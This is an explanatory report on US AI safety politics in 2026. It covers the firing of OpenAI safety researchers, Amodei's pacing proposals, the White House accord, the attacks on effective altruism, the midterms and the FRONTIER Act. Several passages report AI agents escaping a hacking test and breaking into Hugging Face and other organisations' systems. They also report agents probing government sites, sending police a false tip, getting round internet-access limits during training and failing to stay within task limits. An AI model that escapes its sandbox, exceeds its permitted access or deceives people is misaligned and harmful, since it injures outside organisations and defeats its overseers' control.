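Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the attack independently. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had repeatedly warned that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Researchers can often detect a model's plans to misbehave by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but only if that reasoning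 reflects what the model is really doing.

Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. In a letter published on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. They said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

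Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but its silence leaves other employees unsure which conversations with outsiders are allowed. It had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after checking it for secrets, and that OpenAI would have warned him rather than fired him if he had not also complained to the board about poor security.

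David Robinson, a leader of OpenAI's safety team who had recently resigned, spoke to the Associated Press about the voluntary safety accord the labs had just signed at the White House. "This is no substitute for hard law," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. He added that the labs now had only weeks between model generations.

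## Why did lab leaders call for a slowdown in 2026, and how did the government respond?

Several lab leaders called for slower progress in September 2026 because AI agents had broken out of the labs' tests and into other organisations' computers, and because they thought AI was starting to speed up its own development. The Trump administration refused to slow down. Officials blamed the alarm on effective altruists, and the president settled for a voluntary safety accord with six companies. The Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the technology industry, then won control of Congress. In early December the United States still had no federal law on the safety of frontier models.

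### Attacks by AI agents

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

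On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic reported at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. In October, according to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic revealed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

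Jacob Coxon, a little-known engineer, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and called for a pause. The Stanford Review reported that his posts had 175 million views and that 27 members of Congress shared them. Other researchers had left the labs with similar warnings but attracted much less attention. Coxon's warning came two months after a real attack, so it was harder to dismiss as science fiction.

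### What employees and OpenAI asked for

Employees of the leading American labs had already published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July, asking the government to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI. The letter had 1,300 signatories, according to the Stanford Review. Its request was similar to that of the 2023 pause letter, which the heads of the leading labs had refused to sign. Many of the employees had money at stake because they own shares in companies whose value depends on rapid progress.

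On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This was another reversal, because in March 2025 the company had asked for a "purely voluntary" federal partnership. But since 2024 OpenAI had also wanted national rules to replace state ones. Its call for mandatory rules therefore does not show whether it wanted a law stricter than California's or mainly wanted to override California's.

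### Amodei's three steps

The best-known proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), came three days later. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He conceded that it had done little damage, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

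He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside experts, such as METR's staff, roughly the access its own employees have. The experts check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
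3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before AI reached critical levels of capability, but he did not want labs to stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted tighter limits on chip exports and better protection against model theft, so that China could not use the time to overtake America.

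Amodei committed Anthropic to take only the first step on its own. That step would make a lab's conduct easier to verify, but it would not slow anyone down. The second step would slow labs down, but it needs the government's help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. An administration that opposed a slowdown could therefore block the most important part of his plan by not acting.

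Amodei also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but the people who signed the 2023 letter also wanted time to agree on rules and set up independent audits. That work did not depend on having better models, and Amodei was asking for much of it in 2026.

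### How his rivals replied

Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support within hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators on the same terms. A few weeks later, OpenAI fired its main technical contact with METR.

Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

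Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei. On 15 September, he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In his view, each company could decide for itself when to wait.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, and some people read the essay as an appeal to investors. Warning that your industry might cause a catastrophe seems unlikely to attract investors, but slower progress could also protect the companies already in front. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, newsletter writer Alberto's response to the essay, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up.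 Amodei wrote that coordination would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This doesn't make his proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading labs to set the limits.

### The labs' own pauses

Some labs did stop parts of their work. In August OpenAI suspended for two weeks a stage of training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

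OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools, and would resume training only once it was confident it had more safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

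These pauses are better evidence of concern than the essays, because delay costs money. But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after their own systems had misbehaved, and a company that cannot control its agents has practical reasons to stop using them. The pauses with known end dates lasted weeks, while Amodei wanted a year or two. The pauses suggest that a lab will slow down after a visible failure, but it is much less clear whether a lab would slow down to prevent one while its rivals carried on.

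### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Trump rejected the calls at once. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump administration officials then attacked effective altruism (EA). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reported. David Sacks argued that groups linked to EA were promoting strict rules that would handicap America against its competitors. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a coordinated effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

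A memo that circulated in the White House the following week claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline". Some news reports called it a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo found that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. He accused effective altruists of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, and hypothetical future people before the living. He also brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried, but did not link abortion or veganism to Amodei.

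The accusations distort real beliefs. Singer and the longtermists value distant strangers and future people as much as everyone else, not more. Someone who thinks a government owes more to its own citizens can still reject these views. But whether OpenAI can control its agents doesn't depend on anyone's views about shrimp welfare.

Forlini suggests that the attacks were a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Amodei was a convenient target because he had already fallen out with the administration over state laws and the Pentagon's use of Claude. An official told Curi and Caputo that months earlier the White House had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird".

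Effective altruism also had critics outside the Republican Party. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

Effective altruists responded mostly by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson told AFP that their ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, was glad the movement had no leader or spokesperson, but admitted in the Khaleej Times report that its story sometimes went untold as a result.

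The campaign also had trouble explaining why some conservatives shared the fear. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement, and his wife Randan now recruit Republicans, parents and religious leaders to the AI safety cause. In Shapira's interview with the couple, *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Steinhauser says that Trump's voters support safeguards. He is an advocate, so his claim is weak evidence of their views, but he is clearly not the kind of person the memo described.

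The administration's more serious objection was that a slowdown would give China the lead. Chinese state media showed no interest in joining one, and the newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. But the administration had already weakened its argument by being willing to sell AI chips to China. Records released in November showed that the US Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

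### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. In the 308-word accord, the companies agreed to follow safety protocols and to set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The accord also provides for outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "almost a constitution".

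Many founders and investors were delighted. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, speakers at events organised by Andreessen Horowitz praised the government's hands-off approach and predicted that it would raise profits for companies that build AI for defence and security. One analyst said that $13.5 billion of the defence budget would go to autonomous systems and AI. This approval is good evidence that part of the industry still preferred self-policing after the summer's attacks. However, most of these founders and investors do not run frontier labs, and companies that sell AI security products may gain customers when AI is dangerous.

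Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who once advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on AI, thought the accord was weaker than the promises Biden had obtained in 2023, which included specific guidelines for tests and public reports. She said self-regulation had consistently failed. Amodei was more positive, noting that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Both could be right, since the accord could recommend sensible steps and still leave companies free to ignore them.

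The administration did take some action. The FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. Unlike the accord, such an investigation can force companies to hand over documents. The White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small part of what Amodei had asked for in his third step. When Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, officials told the company that reporting such incidents was "not optional", although the administration had just agreed to let the industry regulate itself.

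### Did effective altruists plan the alarm?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a slowdown. It relied on three sets of facts:

- Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the employees' letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for a grantmaker in the movement. Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
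- METR and Redwood Research, whose staff wrote the independent report on the attack, were both started by people who had been active in EA for years. Coefficient Giving is among Redwood's largest donors.
- The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo shared his posts within 15 minutes.

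The timing shows that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, and a few sympathisers probably knew what was coming. This is normal for someone who leaves a job to make a public point, because a newspaper needs time to interview him and check his story. It is not evidence that the same people planned the July letter, and they did not cause the event that started the alarm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible, although it had good reason to play the attack down.

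The links are real, but we would expect to find them even if the groups had not coordinated, because EA donors have paid for much of the world's AI safety research. If, to use an invented figure, 90 per cent of the organisations able to respond to such an attack had some link to the movement, there would be a 66 per cent chance that four responding independently were all linked to it. Finding four links is therefore weak evidence that the groups worked together.

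As with the congressional fellows in 2023, shared funding shows who paid for expertise on the subject, but not that a donor gave instructions or that the report on the attack was wrong. It does make agreement between METR and Redwood weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. The newspaper published no messages or grant conditions showing such instructions, and it identified no errors in the report. It also conceded that the proposed slowdown might reduce existential risk.

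The same method would produce strange results elsewhere. Marc Andreessen's firm helps fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI laws, and organised the events where investors praised the White House. Peter Thiel, who paid for much of Yudkowsky's early work, co-founded The Stanford Review as a student, and Sacks once edited it. These ties don't prove that either man was involved in the article.

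The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* similarly criticises EA organisations for paying recent graduates to recruit students on campuses. This recruitment is deliberate and well funded, and it helps explain why so many lab employees were receptive to warnings about AI. Banks and churches also recruit students, and people recruited through EA can still be right about what they later see at work.

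### Polls and the midterm elections

The campaign against EA did not reassure the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll for the November elections thought AI would do society more harm than good.

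Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. How much AI contributed is uncertain. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, the Center for AI Safety, which once co-sponsored SB 1047, did not claim credit for the victory. It reported that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major factor, but that more of them named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement.

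Voters were clearer about data centres, supporting new restrictions or rejecting new projects in 44 of the 45 local and state ballot questions with complete counts. Campaigners had mostly talked about noise, pollution and electricity bills, so these votes are not evidence that voters feared people would lose control of AI. Blocking a data centre in one state may also just move it to another.

The industry's campaign spending achieved less than its donors had hoped. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First, the pro-regulation group that Anthropic helps to fund, spent more than $63 million and won 10 of 17 races.

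Those figures make Leading the Future look far more successful than it was, because a group can raise its success rate by supporting people who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races, most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to losers. Leading the Future's largest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. OpenAI employees were so angry about that race that Greg Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

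Some of the politicians the group backed also turned out to disagree with it. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules. Meanwhile, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

Musk lost the most money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that he spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

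### What is law and what is only proposed

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI.

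After the election, Trahan rewrote that clause, and on 19 November she published a summary of the new version. It uses "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides only weaker state rules. Suppose Congress gives companies 15 days to report a dangerous incident, while one state gives them 3 days and another gives them 30. An ordinary national standard would set the limit at 15 days everywhere. Under Trahan's version, the first state would keep its 3-day limit, and the limit in the second would drop to 15 days.

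The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build other AI systems. It gives technology companies little of what they wanted from preemption, since a company that operates nationally would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Courts might have to decide which of two rules is "more protective". Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan had not released the full text.

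Amodei had moved in the same direction. In 2025 he accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for a stronger federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement and give the government a role in pacing frontier AI development. He wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, but he still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

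The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed most of these ideas, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he complained that the labs, partly to protect trade secrets, had not given evaluators the full access they had promised. If he is right, labs are already having difficulty with the one step they could take without the government.

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status in early December 2026 |
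|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Law, taking effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Federal agencies | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
| FTC statement that federal rules override some state AI laws | Nobody yet | Proposed in July |
| White House accord | Its six corporate signatories | Voluntary |
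| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Bill, with a rewrite under way |
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier developers | Proposal |

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws has been a statute. Democrats will struggle to pass a statute of their own. Even if they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoes the bill, they need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override the veto.

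States may act sooner, and some Republican state legislators support AI safety laws. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator in a June primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027. The original FRONTIER Act would probably have blocked much of Fiefia's bill, while Trahan's version would let Utah keep any part stricter than federal law.
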